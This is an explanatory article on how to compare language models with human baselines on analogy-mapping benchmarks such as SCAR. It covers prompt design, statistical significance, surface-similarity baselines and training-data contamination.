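The most useful thing to publish is every person's answer to every problem. For each problem, Turney published how many people made no errors, two errors and so on. He didn't report system accuracy for people, but readers can still calculate it from these counts and compare his colleagues with later groups. He also printed the agreement for each pair, so readers can spot doubtful entries in his key. The per-problem scores from Jacob and colleagues show that the length of the lists can't be the main reason for the low average. SCAR's human baseline consists of four averages, so readers can't find out why the students seem to have got so many pairs wrong in the analogies they failed.

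Results for individual problems also show whether people and models find the same analogies hard. Two groups can have the same average score but fail on completely different problems, as people and GPT-4 did when they judged paragraphs about bats and submarines.

#### Spread between people

An average hides how much people differ, and in a small group they often differ from each other by more than the model differs from their average. Turney's participants mapped between 71.8% and 97.1% of the pairs correctly, with a standard deviation of 7.2 points. His program scored 91.5%, above the human average, but eight of the 22 people beat it. Reporting that the program did better than 14 of 22 colleagues is more informative than reporting that it scored four points above the human average, because it doesn't suggest that the program outdid people in general.

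Turney warned that comparing the average of many people with the score of a single program can be misleading. A typical person in his test got most problems completely right and a few partly wrong. A baseline should therefore include at least the range and standard deviation along with the average, and preferably everyone's scores, so that readers can see where a model would rank in the group.

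## Running language models and judging the gap to people

A language model has no fixed score on a matching test. The wording of the prompt, the material that comes with it and luck can each move the result by several points, and the best model with a published SCAR score is only about five points behind the human testers. To interpret a gap that small, a tester needs a careful procedure:

1. Set some analogies aside for trying out prompts, and leave them out of the final score.
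2. Write several wordings of the same instructions.
3. Decide whether the solver gets a worked example and background descriptions, and give people the same material.
4. Choose the temperature and the reasoning setting, and report them.
5. Run every wording several times on every analogy, and reshuffle the lists each time.
6. Have a program read the final pairs, and count unreadable answers as wrong.
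7. Keep the result for every single analogy, for models and people alike.

Neither Yuan and colleagues in 2023 nor Barakat and Kochmar in 2026 followed all seven steps. Their results show how much the steps matter.

### Prompts, examples and descriptions in 2023

Yuan and colleagues wrote ten versions of the matching prompt and reported scores for the best one. The table gives system accuracy on the English analogies for four OpenAI models of the time.

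| Model (% of analogies fully correct) | Lists only | Worked example | Background descriptions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, version 002 | 36.2 | 40.3 | 34.5 | 41.3 |
| InstructGPT, version 003 | 36.3 | 40.5 | 37.3 | 42.6 |
| ChatGPT | 46.6 | 51.3 | 52.5 | 57.4 |
| GPT-4 | 58.5 | 59.3 | 63.0 | 64.0 |

The human testers got 83.4%, so even GPT-4's best setup left it 19 points behind.

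A worked example raised scores by four or five points for the weaker models and by less than one for GPT-4. The example partly helps by showing the model what an answer should look like. Vicuna, a small open model, got 9% of single pairs right without an example, far below chance, and 41% with one.

The worked example in a prompt should not be one of the test items. One of the printed prompts compares the immune system to an army, an analogy that is in SCAR, and Yuan and colleagues don't mention leaving it out of the scoring. With 400 analogies, this changes the score by at most a quarter of a percentage point, but on a test of twenty problems, like Turney's, it could change the score by five points.

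In English, background descriptions raised ChatGPT's score by six points and GPT-4's by four and a half, but lowered the score of one InstructGPT version. In Chinese, they raised the scores of all these models, by 15 to 16 points for the two InstructGPT versions and by four for GPT-4. Yuan and colleagues concluded that the models had trouble with specialised Chinese terms, which the descriptions explained.

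They also tested two ways of getting a model to reason before it answers: adding the sentence "Let's think step by step", and giving a worked example that explains each pair and then states the final mapping. Both helped GPT-4 and hurt ChatGPT and InstructGPT, and the explained example worked better than the added sentence. Yuan and colleagues attribute the drop to the weaker models' flawed reasoning. This makes sense for a one-to-one task, because a model that wrongly pairs the diaphragm with the pupil can no longer pair the aperture with the pupil. GPT-4 also wrote the explanations in the printed example, so their style may have suited GPT-4 best.

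Later work on stories also found that the effect of reasoning depends on the model and the material. In *Enhancing Structural Mapping with LLM-derived Abstractions for Analogical Reasoning in Narratives* (2026), step-by-step prompting raised one small model's accuracy from 52% to 79% on near analogies (those between similar stories) but lowered it from 52% to 42% on far analogies. A second small model's accuracy hardly changed on either kind.

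Many newer models reason on their own, and their scores mean little without the effort level, which the user sets. On *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on business data tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 gained 17 points between low and medium effort, six more at high effort and another four at the next level up.

### Temperature, repeated runs and reading the answer

Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each word. The model gives every possible next word a probability, and the temperature T reshapes these probabilities:

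adjusted probability ∝ (original probability)^(1/T)

Suppose a model has reached the diaphragm and gives "iris" a probability of 60% and "pupil", the wrong answer, 40%. At a temperature of 1, it picks "pupil" in about four runs out of ten. At 0.2, which Barakat and Kochmar used for all their models, the probability of "pupil" falls to 12%. A low temperature therefore makes answers more stable but doesn't eliminate the mistake.

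Researchers can't always use the same temperature for every model. In *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, the researchers left two OpenAI reasoning models on the provider's default settings. To account for chance variation, they had each model complete every word analogy ten times with each of four equivalent prompts, for 40 answers per analogy.

Barakat and Kochmar ran each setup once and list this among their limitations. Averaging repeated runs would reduce the random variation in a score. For example, if a model always solved 280 of SCAR's 400 analogies, never solved 56 and had an even chance on each of the other 64, its expected score would be 78%. A single run would typically differ from that by about one point, and the average of ten runs by about 0.3 points.

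However, repeated runs don't remove the larger uncertainty from the choice of analogies. Another 400 analogies of the same kind would contain more or fewer that the model can solve. In this example, the total standard error (the typical distance between a measured score and the true one) is 2.1 points with one run and still 1.8 with ten. Ten runs are worth doing when a tester compares two prompts on the same items, because chance variation between runs is then the main problem. To measure a model's general ability more precisely, the tester needs more analogies.

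A model that explains its reasoning may write down one pairing, reject it and settle on another, so the program that reads its output should use only the final list. The explained example in Yuan and colleagues' prompt helps because it ends with a sentence giving the final answer. The program also has to record which side each word comes from, since "lens" is in both the camera list and the eye list.

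### Twelve newer models in May 2026

Barakat and Kochmar repeated the matching test on the English version of SCAR with twelve models from six families. They chose the models from the public rankings of OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many models, and balanced performance against cost. Their selection therefore leaves out the most expensive models of the time. They measured system accuracy and shuffled both lists in the matching test.

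| Model | Developer | Lists only (%) | With descriptions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4-Fast | xAI | 78 | 76 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 76 | 70 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | OpenAI | 72 | 69 |
| Qwen3-32B | Alibaba | 71 | 65 |
| Qwen3-14B | Alibaba | 70 | 68 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | OpenAI | 68 | 66 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | OpenAI | 68 | 66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Google | 64 | 54 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 62 | 56 |
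| Llama 3.1 70B | Meta | 60 | 57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta | 46 | 40 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | OpenAI | 46 | 37 |
| Average | | 65.0 | 60.3 |

Given only the lists, ten of the twelve models beat GPT-4's 2023 score of 58.5%. Grok-4-Fast leads DeepSeek-R1 by only eight analogies, too few to say which is better.

Model size explains some of the differences in score, but not most. The largest Llama model has almost six times as many parameters as the middle one and scored two points higher, and both did worse than Alibaba's model with 14 billion parameters. A built-in reasoning mode may matter more. The seven models with this mode scored between 64% and 78%, and the other five between 46% and 68%. However, Barakat and Kochmar don't report which models had the mode switched on, and the two groups differ in other ways too.

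#### Why descriptions hurt

All twelve models scored lower when given background descriptions, by two to ten points. If the descriptions made no difference, all twelve scores would move in the same direction by chance about once in 2,000 tries. This figure slightly overstates the evidence, because the models worked on the same analogies and read the same texts, but the drop across all twelve is still much stronger evidence than any one model's drop.

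In 2023, the same kind of description had helped ChatGPT and GPT-4. This time, the weakest models, GPT-4.1-nano and the smallest Llama, lost nine and six points. If descriptions no longer helped because newer models already know the science, these two should have lost the least or even gained. Barakat and Kochmar suggest that the extra context gets in the way. The descriptions are much longer than the lists, so the model has to find the relevant facts in a lot of other text.

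The prompts also differed between the two studies, and the 2023 scores come from the best of ten prompts. To find out whether descriptions help or hurt, someone would need to run the same models with both studies' prompts, each with and without descriptions. Until then, testers should measure both.

#### How much came from the model

Barakat and Kochmar also changed one thing at a time to find where the improvement since 2023 came from. They report only the size of each step, in words, but working back from the final 78% gives approximate scores.

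| Setup | Change (points) | Approximate score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, as Yuan and colleagues ran it | | 63% |
| Grok-4-Fast in place of GPT-4 | +10.8 | 74% |
| New hand-written prompt | +5.5 | 79.5% |
| The same prompt inside DSPy | −1.5 | 78% |

DSPy is a programming framework that builds prompts from a description of the inputs and outputs. Barakat and Kochmar used its chain-of-thought module, which has the model reason before answering. They conclude that automated prompt optimisation doesn't improve on a hand-written prompt for this task. The evidence for that is weak, since the 1.5-point difference is six analogies in a single run.

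The better model accounts for most of the gain, and its share may be larger than it appears in the table. The starting score of about 63% matches GPT-4's English score with background descriptions, while the final 78% is a score without them. If Barakat and Kochmar did start from GPT-4's score with descriptions, the fairer comparison is with its 58.5% on the lists alone, and the new model would have added about 15 points. The prompt's share applies only to Grok-4-Fast, because nobody tested the new prompt on GPT-4, where it might have helped more or less.

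### Is 78% really below the human score?

The standard error of a share p measured on n items is:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

If a model maps 78% of 400 analogies correctly, the standard error of its accuracy is √(0.78 × 0.22 / 400), or 2.1 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 74% to 82%.

The human score also has a standard error. To compare two scores from separate sets of answers, a tester divides the gap between them by the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. If the result is more than 1.96, the gap is significant at the usual 5% level.

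| Human score in the comparison | Gap to 78% | Standard error of the gap | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83.4%, treated as 400 answers | 5.4 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| 83.4%, treated as 800 answers | 5.4 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| 86%, treated as 400 answers | 8.0 | 2.7 | 3.0 |

The gap is just short of significance with the correct English figure of 83.4%, but clearly significant with the 86% that Barakat and Kochmar cite. The middle row shows that the gap can be significant or not even with the correct figure. The two students apparently gave 800 answers, but two answers to the same analogy aren't independent, so the effective sample size is between 400 and 800.

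In 2023, GPT-4 scored 58.5%, eight standard errors below the human score, so choosing 83% or 86% for that score would not have changed the conclusion.

#### Comparing analogy by analogy

All of these calculations treat the model and the people as if they had taken different tests. They took the same one, so a paired comparison is more appropriate. McNemar's test uses only the analogies on which the two solvers differ. If b is the number that only the person got right and c the number that only the model got right, then:

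gap in standard errors = (b − c) / √(b + c)

Suppose one person solves 334 of the 400 analogies (83.5%) and a model solves 312 (78%). These totals stay the same in every row below, and only the number of analogies they both get wrong changes.

| Both wrong | Only the person right (b) | Only the model right (c) | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88 | 66 | 1.8 |
| 15 | 73 | 51 | 2.0 |
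| 40 | 48 | 26 | 2.6 |
| 66 | 22 | 0 | 4.7 |

If the person's failures are unrelated to the model's, both fail on about 15 of the same analogies, and the paired test gives nearly the same answer as the earlier one. If they mostly fail on the same analogies, perhaps because the answer key is doubtful there, the evidence that the person is better is much stronger. Calculating the overlap requires the answers to individual analogies, but the two SCAR papers give only totals for people.

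Some SCAR analogies also share a system, so a solver who misunderstands that system may fail several analogies at once. This makes the effective number of items smaller than 400 and the interval wider. The problem is more extreme in *Argo-Bench*, where many tasks are variants of one scenario. The researchers therefore estimated their uncertainty by repeatedly drawing whole scenarios at random and recalculating the scores. Even when they compared models task by task, one model's lead of 8.4 points over another had an interval from 0.5 to 15.4. For SCAR, a tester could similarly draw groups of analogies that share a system.

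#### What two people can't show

A paired test of one model against two students would show only whether the model does worse than those two, not whether it does worse than graduate students in general. The broader comparison depends on how much people differ from one another.

If one student scored 80.4% and the other 86.4%, their average would be 83.4%, with a standard error of three points (half the difference). With a sample of two, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 12.7, compared with 1.96 for a large sample. The interval for the average student would run from 45% to 121%, so it would exclude only averages below 45%. With twenty people, the multiplier drops to 2.1, and the standard error would usually be much smaller.

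Grok-4-Fast made somewhat more errors on SCAR than two graduate students did, and the difference could be partly due to chance. The data don't show whether it maps scientific analogies less accurately than educated people in general.

### Choosing the prompt on the test items

Yuan and colleagues tried ten prompts to reduce the influence of any one wording. But they chose the best one by its score on the test, and a score chosen this way is too high on average because it partly reflects luck that wouldn't recur in a new run.

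The model with 64 uncertain analogies shows how large the effect could be. Suppose ten prompts are equally good, so their scores differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of one point. The best of ten such scores is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the tester would report about 79.5% for a model whose expected score is 78%. This 1.5-point increase is as large as the one Barakat and Kochmar attribute to DSPy. Real prompts also differ in quality, and choosing the best one is legitimate to the extent that its higher score reflects that difference.

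Keeping the best result from several sets of instructions favors the models, since nobody reports doing the same with the two students. Correcting for this bias would slightly widen the 25-point gap in 2023, but the bias matters much more for a gap of five points. Barakat and Kochmar wrote a new prompt that gained 5.5 points, and they don't describe using a separate set of analogies to develop it. Picking the top score among twelve models has a similar effect, because the top score is more likely to have been helped by chance than hurt by it.

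One remedy is to choose the prompt on 100 analogies and report the score on the other 300. This widens the interval somewhat, from about 4.1 points each way to 4.7 at a score of 78%. A tester who wants to score all 400 can split them in half, choose the prompt on each half and score it on the other. Reporting the average over all prompts is simpler. Yuan and colleagues did this for their three strongest models in a separate analysis and found that the models were sensitive to the prompt's wording.

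### Scores by domain

Small samples are an even bigger problem when a tester breaks a score down. Yuan and colleagues reported GPT-4's system accuracy for each pair of domains, such as biology with engineering, in a coloured grid. They concluded that performance varies considerably between domains, that GPT-4 may have difficulty with analogies within literature, and that its high accuracy between biology and chemistry shows potential for transferring knowledge.

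About 60% of the filled cells in the grid are exactly 0%, 50% or 100%. Most of that pattern would appear even if GPT-4 were equally good in every cell. GPT-4's best overall score in English is 64%, and the table shows what a solver with a 64% chance of getting each analogy right would score in cells of two and four analogies.

| Analogies in the cell | Chance of 0% | Chance of 50% | Chance of 100% |
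|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13% | 46% | 41% |
| 4 | 2% | 32% | 17% |

The literature row contains only the values 33%, 50% and 100%, which two or three analogies per cell could produce. The 100% for biology and chemistry would not be surprising if that cell held four analogies, because a solver with 64% accuracy gets all four right about one time in six.

A few cells must be larger, since GPT-4's score of 81.5% within history is possible only with at least 27 analogies (22 correct out of 27). With 27 analogies, that score is 17.5 points, or 1.9 standard errors, above the overall score. Among more than sixty domain pairs, about four should differ from the overall score by that much by chance. The score for biology with physics, 73.9%, is possible only with at least 23 analogies and is only one standard error above the overall score.

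GPT-4 may well be better at some subjects than others, but this grid can't show which. Merging the domains into two groups of 200 analogies each would reduce the standard error of the difference to about five points. A tester could then detect a ten-point gap between, for example, the natural sciences and everything else.

### Turning the gap into a rating

Some researchers convert the distance between a system's scores and people's into a rating of how humanlike the system is. Donvito and Lieto (2026), in *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy*, do this with the Minimal Cognitive Grid, which combines three ratings. Half of the total comes from how closely a system's mechanism follows psychological theories, a quarter from how many kinds of task it can do, and a quarter from how well its performance matches people's.

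The performance rating should combine accuracy, error patterns and response times, although no usable times were available. For accuracy, Donvito and Lieto average the gaps between model and human scores over several tests and then calculate:

accuracy match = 1 / (1 + |average gap|)

The gap is written as a fraction, so 10 percentage points is 0.10. Donvito and Lieto don't apply the formula to SCAR, but the published scores can be used to show how it works.

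| Solver | SCAR system accuracy | Gap to 83.4% | Accuracy match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical perfect solver | 100% | +16.6 | 0.86 |
| Grok-4-Fast, 2026 | 78% | −5.4 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4, 2023 | 58.5% | −24.9 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, 2026 | 46% | −37.4 | 0.73 |
| Alpaca, 2023 | 1.75% | −81.6 | 0.55 |

A perfect solver rates lower than Grok-4-Fast because the formula lowers a model's rating for doing either better or worse than people. That suits the grid's purpose of finding models that could explain human thinking, but it makes the rating useless for deciding whether models or people map more accurately. The scale is also very compressed, since a gap of 100 points would still get 0.5. Positive and negative gaps cancel out in the average, so a model that beats people by 20 points on one test and trails them by 20 on another gets a perfect 1.

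Missing data distort the ratings more. Where Donvito and Lieto have information on error patterns, they average it with the accuracy match, and a model whose errors differ from people's gets a zero for that half. Where they have none, they use the accuracy match alone. As a result, GPT-4 gets 0.47 on AnaloBench's one-sentence stories, although it was only seven points behind people. Flan-T5 gets 0.71 on another story test, where it was 41 points behind and nobody had compared its errors with people's. Across the language models in their table, the five ratings with error data average 0.44 and the four without average 0.75.

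One of Donvito and Lieto's error codes also conflicts with their text. They report that Llama, like people, did worse as a set of visual puzzles became more complex, and they describe this as a similarity in error patterns, but they code Llama's errors as unlike people's in their table. With the opposite code, Llama's rating on those puzzles would be about 0.94 rather than 0.44, slightly above the 0.92 of the Structure-Mapping Engine, which ranks far ahead of the language models on performance.

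Donvito and Lieto misdescribe SCAR when they cite it as evidence that language models don't respect one-to-one mapping. They say it has over 400 analogies with confusable wrong options, and that GPT-4 often chose structurally incorrect completions. SCAR has exactly 400 analogies, and its matching task has no wrong options to choose, because every listed part belongs in the answer. The confusable options are in the separate relation test that Yuan and colleagues built from exam questions.

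Mapping errors also don't show that language models break the one-to-one rule. A solver who swaps the iris and the pupil makes two errors but still gives each part exactly one partner. To show that models break the rule, a tester would have to count answers that use a part twice, and the SCAR paper doesn't report that number. Donvito and Lieto have a better argument, which is that language models have no built-in rule enforcing one-to-one pairing. Giving language models full credit for one-to-one mapping would raise their overall rating from 0.32 to about 0.37, still below the 0.41 of the next system, so their ranking wouldn't change.

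### The strongest models of late 2026

Nobody appears to have published SCAR matching scores for the leading models of late 2026, such as Claude Opus 5.5 or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Barakat's master's thesis, *Toward Usable Scientific Analogies* (2026), again evaluates twelve models and again finds Grok-4-Fast best at matching without descriptions. *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (2026) covers newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Kimi-K3, but tests them on letter sequences, where the solver works out a rule and applies it to a new string. This task doesn't measure how well a model matches corresponding parts, such as those of a camera and an eye.

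The missing scores are not evidence that these models do worse than people. Grok-4-Fast, one of twelve fairly cheap models, scored within a few points of the students, and a stronger model may now score higher than they did. By the same unpaired calculation, a model would need about 88%, or 353 of the 400 analogies, to be significantly ahead of the students' 83.4%. The test would take only 400 short prompts per run, but the comparison would still rest on the same two students.

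## Ruling out surface similarity and memorised analogies

A solver can match the nucleus to the sun without thinking about orbits. It may rely on the similarity of the two words, or remember the comparison from a textbook. Both answers would be marked correct, so a high score is good evidence of mapping by relations only if the tester has checked how well a solver could score on the same items using word similarity or memory alone.

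### Likeness of parts and likeness of relations

In his 2008 study, Turney wrote out what each kind of solver tries to maximise. Suppose a problem has m parts on each side, and a mapping M gives the part a the partner M(a). A solver who goes by surface similarity picks the mapping whose partners are most alike in total:

similarity score = sum over all parts i of sim(aᵢ, M(aᵢ))

A solver who goes by relations takes every two parts of the first system and compares the relation between them with the relation between their partners:

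relational score = sum over all i < j of rel(aᵢ : aⱼ, M(aᵢ) : M(aⱼ))

With seven parts, the similarity score adds up seven numbers and the relational score adds up 21.

The two scores can favour different mappings. Jacob and colleagues gave people a problem about water and heat, and three of its parts are enough to show this. Water, pressure and pipe go with heat, temperature and iron, because a difference in pressure drives water through a pipe as a difference in temperature drives heat through iron. Suppose a program rates the likeness of the words as follows (the numbers are invented):

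| | Heat | Temperature | Iron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Pressure | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Pipe | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The correct mapping has a similarity score of 0.3 + 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.4. Pairing water with temperature and pressure with heat gives 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.6, and no other mapping gets more than 0.8. A solver who goes by likeness therefore makes the swap. The relational score, again with invented numbers, favours the correct mapping:

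| Relation in the water system | Correct mapping | Likeness | Swapped mapping | Likeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| water : pressure | heat : temperature | 0.8 | temperature : heat | 0.3 |
| water : pipe | heat : iron | 0.9 | temperature : iron | 0.2 |
| pressure : pipe | temperature : iron | 0.5 | heat : iron | 0.2 |
| Relational score | | 2.2 | | 0.7 |

The swap leaves the pipe with its correct partner, so one of the three word similarities stays the same, but all three relations change. Turney says that a change to any part of a mapping affects the whole relational score, which is exactly true for three parts. In a seven-part problem, a swap changes 11 of the 21 relations but only two of the seven word similarities, so it still affects the relational score more.

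To measure the relations, Turney's program searched 50 billion words of web pages for short phrases that contain two parts of the same system, such as "a sun centered solar system". It replaced the parts with X and Y and counted how often each pattern occurred. It treated two relations as alike if their patterns had similar frequencies. Turney compared the program with 15 methods that maximise the similarity score. Seven measured how alike words are, using a dictionary-like database or large collections of text. One used only the words' parts of speech, and the other seven combined word likeness with parts of speech.

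| Method | Pairs correct on the twenty problems |
|---|---|
| Relational program | 91.5% |
| People | 87.6% |
| Best similarity measure, with hand-coded word classes | 76.8% |
| Best similarity measure alone | 55.9% |
| Hand-coded word classes alone | 44.8% |
| Random pairing | about 15% |

The relational program and the people both did significantly better than the method that scored 76.8%. That method had an advantage, because Turney labelled the word classes by hand and used the answer key to settle ambiguous cases. It was also the best of 15 methods on the test items themselves, which tends to inflate a score.

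The 55.9% matters more for test design. Turney tried to avoid analogies whose matched terms resemble each other, but a method that ignores relations still got nearly four times as many pairs right as random guessing would. Even an analogy between distant topics may therefore be partly solvable without using relations.

Short lists make the problem worse. Turney drew ten random sets of three parts from each of his problems. On these small problems, the best similarity method got 88.0% of the pairs right and the relational program got 93.3%. When the methods could also use the other parts of the original problem, the relational program's score rose to 97.3%, while the similarity method's stayed about the same at 87.0%. Extra parts help a solver that uses relations because each one adds relations that the mapping has to fit.

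### Matching SCAR's parts by embeddings

Yuan and colleagues tried to solve SCAR without having a language model write the answers. They embedded every part, measured how similar the parts of one system were to those of the other, and used three simple procedures to choose the pairs. The highest-similarity procedure pairs each part of the first system with the most similar part of the second, even if that part is already paired. The greedy procedure selects the most similar pair, removes both parts and repeats. The Kuhn-Munkres procedure finds the one-to-one mapping with the highest total similarity, which is the mapping that maximises Turney's similarity score.

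Two parts of the camera and two of the eye show how the procedures can differ. These likenesses are invented too:

| | Iris | Pupil |
|---|---|---|
| Diaphragm | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Aperture | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The highest-similarity procedure pairs both camera parts with the pupil. The greedy procedure first pairs diaphragm with pupil, at 0.50, which leaves aperture with iris, so it gets both wrong. Kuhn-Munkres picks the mapping with the highest total similarity, which is the correct one (0.85, against 0.70 for the greedy mapping). It doesn't use the fact that a diaphragm changes the size of an aperture.

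Yuan and colleagues reported the procedures' system accuracy only in a bar chart, without numbers. The highest-similarity procedure did badly, and the other two did better. The chart's scale ends at 60%, so presumably none of them reached GPT-4's best English score of 64%.

One-to-one matching helps because the answer key never uses a partner twice, so the highest-similarity procedure fails the whole analogy whenever it repeats one. With four parts, random choices produce a perfect mapping once in 256 tries if partners can repeat, and once in 24 if they can't. The constraint also lets a solver use easy pairs to settle hard ones. If "lens" clearly goes with "lens", every other part has one fewer candidate.

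The researchers first concluded that humanlike analogical reasoning doesn't rely solely on surface similarity, because the highest-similarity procedure failed. That may be true, but the failure is weak evidence for it, since the procedure would do badly even if the embeddings contained most of the needed information. The same embeddings gave better results under a better procedure, which suggests that they do contain a good deal of it.

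Their second conclusion, that the language models' poor results might be due to weak mapping ability, doesn't follow either. The experiment shows that a one-to-one rule helps a procedure that lacked one, but the language models' prompt already included that rule. The models might have failed because they didn't follow the rule, lacked information about what a choroid does, or had all the facts but combined them badly. Only the first and the last would count as weak mapping.

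*The Curious Case of Analogies* uses a procedure that could separate these explanations. Before testing a model on "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to", the researchers checked that it could name the author of each book when asked directly. They dropped any analogy if the model didn't know one of the facts. The models had 7 to 14 billion parameters, and each still failed at least 500 of the remaining analogies. So small models can know both facts and fail to connect them, at least in four-term analogies. For SCAR, a tester would ask about each system separately, for example which part of the eye changes the size of the pupil. Errors on analogies whose facts the model knows would support the researchers' conclusion.

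The embedding scores are more useful as a check on the test itself. If a tester runs Kuhn-Munkres on all 400 analogies, the ones it solves can be solved without using relations. Suppose it solves 160, and a language model that scores 78% overall gets 95% of those and 67% of the other 240. The 67% is the better measure of how well the model maps relations. People need to be scored separately on the same 240 analogies, because these will include a larger share of hard items and of items with a doubtful answer key.

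Embeddings can predict a lot about SCAR. In Barakat and Kochmar's retrieval test, embeddings alone ranked an accepted source system first among more than 200 candidates for 19.5% of the targets. Random choice would succeed around 1% of the time. Accepted sources for the same target were also about twice as similar to each other as randomly shuffled ones (0.368 against 0.180).

However, a high embedding score doesn't prove that the partners are alike in any ordinary sense. Embedding models learn from text, and many books compare the eye to a camera. "Aperture" and "pupil" may have similar embeddings partly because of that comparison, in which case the matcher's result depends partly on analogies people have already written down.

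### Items in which likeness points the wrong way

On most items, a solver who matches parts by likeness gets some pairs right and others wrong, as does a solver who understands part of the analogy. A cross-mapped item distinguishes these solvers because a part of one system resembles a part of the other that has a different role. The example with Fido, Fluffy and Squeaky is a small cross-mapped item, since Fluffy is chased in one sentence and chases in the other.

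A three-part version of the test can use a food chain. One list is grass, rabbit, fox, and the other is rabbit, fox, eagle. Matched by role, grass goes with rabbit, rabbit with fox and fox with eagle. A solver that matches by surface similarity pairs rabbit with rabbit and fox with fox, which leaves grass with eagle, so it gets every pair wrong. Random pairing would get one pair in three right on average, so a score well below that suggests the solver is matching by similarity.

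In 1986, Dedre Gentner and Cecile Toupin published an experiment in which children acted out a story with toy characters and then repeated it with new ones. In the hardest version, a new character looked like one from the first story but had to play a different character's part. Accuracy dropped sharply as the correspondences between characters became less obvious. The older children, aged eight to ten, could still transfer the story accurately if it had an explicit causal structure. Turney cites later work in which Gentner found that children rely mainly on shared attributes at first and gradually switch to relations.

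Adults can be misled by word associations too. About 15% of Jacob and colleagues' participants swapped the partners of water and pressure, perhaps because they associated "water" with "temperature". The researchers say that FAME does not make this error because it relies on relations. Turney's version of the problem contains the same four words, and three of his 22 participants missed each of the two pairs, so at most 14% can have made the swap there.

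The agreement between the two studies suggests that association was the cause, but neither study can prove it. Some people may not know whether heat corresponds to the water or to the pressure, which is a real question in physics teaching. People also don't always pair similar words. Five of Turney's 22 participants failed to pair "oxygen" with "oxygen" in the problem on combustion and respiration, where that was the right answer.

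A test needs a control and a cross-mapped version of each analogy to isolate the effect of surface similarity. The control for the food chain could pair grass, rabbit and fox with plankton, herring and seal, which have the same feeding relations and no repeated words. The difference in accuracy between the two versions shows how much misleading similarity reduces performance. The instructions have to define matching parts as those with the same role, because a person who pairs rabbit with rabbit might have understood "match" in its everyday sense.

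*Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (Gupta, Liu and Zou, 2026) used such matched versions on a different kind of analogy task. A model sees word pairs, such as a country and its capital, with symbols attached. It works out the rule behind the symbols and applies it to a new pair. The prompt also contains other sets of examples as distractors. In the harder version, these involve the same kind of word pair as the target but follow a different rule. On average across five small open models, accuracy fell when the distractors were similar, and the drop was larger than on the maths problems in the same benchmark. The target problem was the same in both versions, so the similarity of the distractors must have caused the drop. But the task tests whether a model can find a rule among competing ones, so the result may not carry over to matching two lists.

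Other evidence suggests that language models can follow a relation when a more common association is available. In *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, raters judged that the models' completions of four-term analogies preserved the relation better than people's. For "diary is to person as crown is to", the models produced "monarch", which the raters preferred to the best human answer, "king". Testers should therefore measure how much a model relies on surface similarity rather than assume that it does.

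### GPT-3.5 on published and extended analogies

A model can recall an analogy from memory instead of reasoning it out, even when the two sides have nothing in common on the surface. Jacob and colleagues raised this concern in 2023 when they compared FAME with GPT-3.5 on 80 four-term analogies published in 2010, half between close topics and half between distant ones. For example, "answer is to riddle" is matched with "solution is to problem" in the close version and "key is to lock" in the distant one. They found some of the answers with a simple web search, so GPT-3.5 might have seen them in training. Their own extended versions of the distant analogies were not on the web. The table shows the share of problems that each solver mapped without an error.

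| Problems | Parts per side | Chance | GPT-3.5, colon format | GPT-3.5, arrow format | FAME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published, close topics | 2 | 50% | 92% | 88% | 85% |
| Published, distant topics | 2 | 50% | 80% | 80% | 77.5% |
| Extended | 3.3 on average | 13.1% | 44% | 58% | 77.8% |

Memorisation of the published items could explain the drop from 80% to 44% or 58%, but the extended problems are larger as well as new, and size alone lowers the score because guesses succeed less often. Suppose GPT-3.5 knew the answer to 60% of the distant analogies and guessed on the rest. It would score 60% + 40% × 50% = 80%, as it actually did. If it also knew 60% of the extended problems and guessed on the others, it would score 60% + 40% × 13.1%, or about 65%.

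The 58% in the arrow format is less than one standard error below that, since the standard error for 36 problems is about eight points. Less lucky guessing could explain this result without any memorisation. The 44% in the colon format is too low for that, but some of GPT-3.5's answers weren't valid mappings, and longer lists give a model more chances to get the format wrong.

The extended problems aren't entirely new either, because they contain the published ones. For example, one mapping in the researchers' study of people adds "logic" and "mechanism" to "answer", "riddle", "key" and "lock". A solver who remembers that "answer" goes with "key" and "riddle" with "lock" gets the third pair by elimination. Most of the extended problems probably have three parts, so remembering the published analogies should have helped GPT-3.5 on those too. This makes the drop harder to explain by memory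 alone.

Four groups of items would be needed to separate size from novelty, and the study covers only two:

| | Two parts | Three or more parts |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 80% (distant topics) | Not tested |
| New | Not tested | 44% or 58%, though built around published pairs |

FAME's steady score is inconclusive because one of the program's several sources of relations is GPT-3, an earlier language model. Without GPT-3, FAME's score on the distant published analogies fell from 77.5% to 50%. The comparison is therefore between two systems that both depended on a language model's training data.

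### What newer models may have seen

Some of SCAR's material was public before the benchmark was written, because its writers started from analogies on websites and included most of Turney's problem on sound and light. The benchmark has been online with its answers since 2023, and the paper prints several complete mappings.

GPT-4 came out two months before the SCAR paper, so its training data could have included the older analogies but not the benchmark. All twelve models that Barakat and Kochmar tested came out after the paper. Exposure to SCAR could therefore explain some of the 19-point rise from GPT-4 to the best of the twelve, a possibility that Barakat and Kochmar don't list among their limitations. Exposure doesn't guarantee a good score, because the two weakest of the twelve got only 46%, well below GPT-4.

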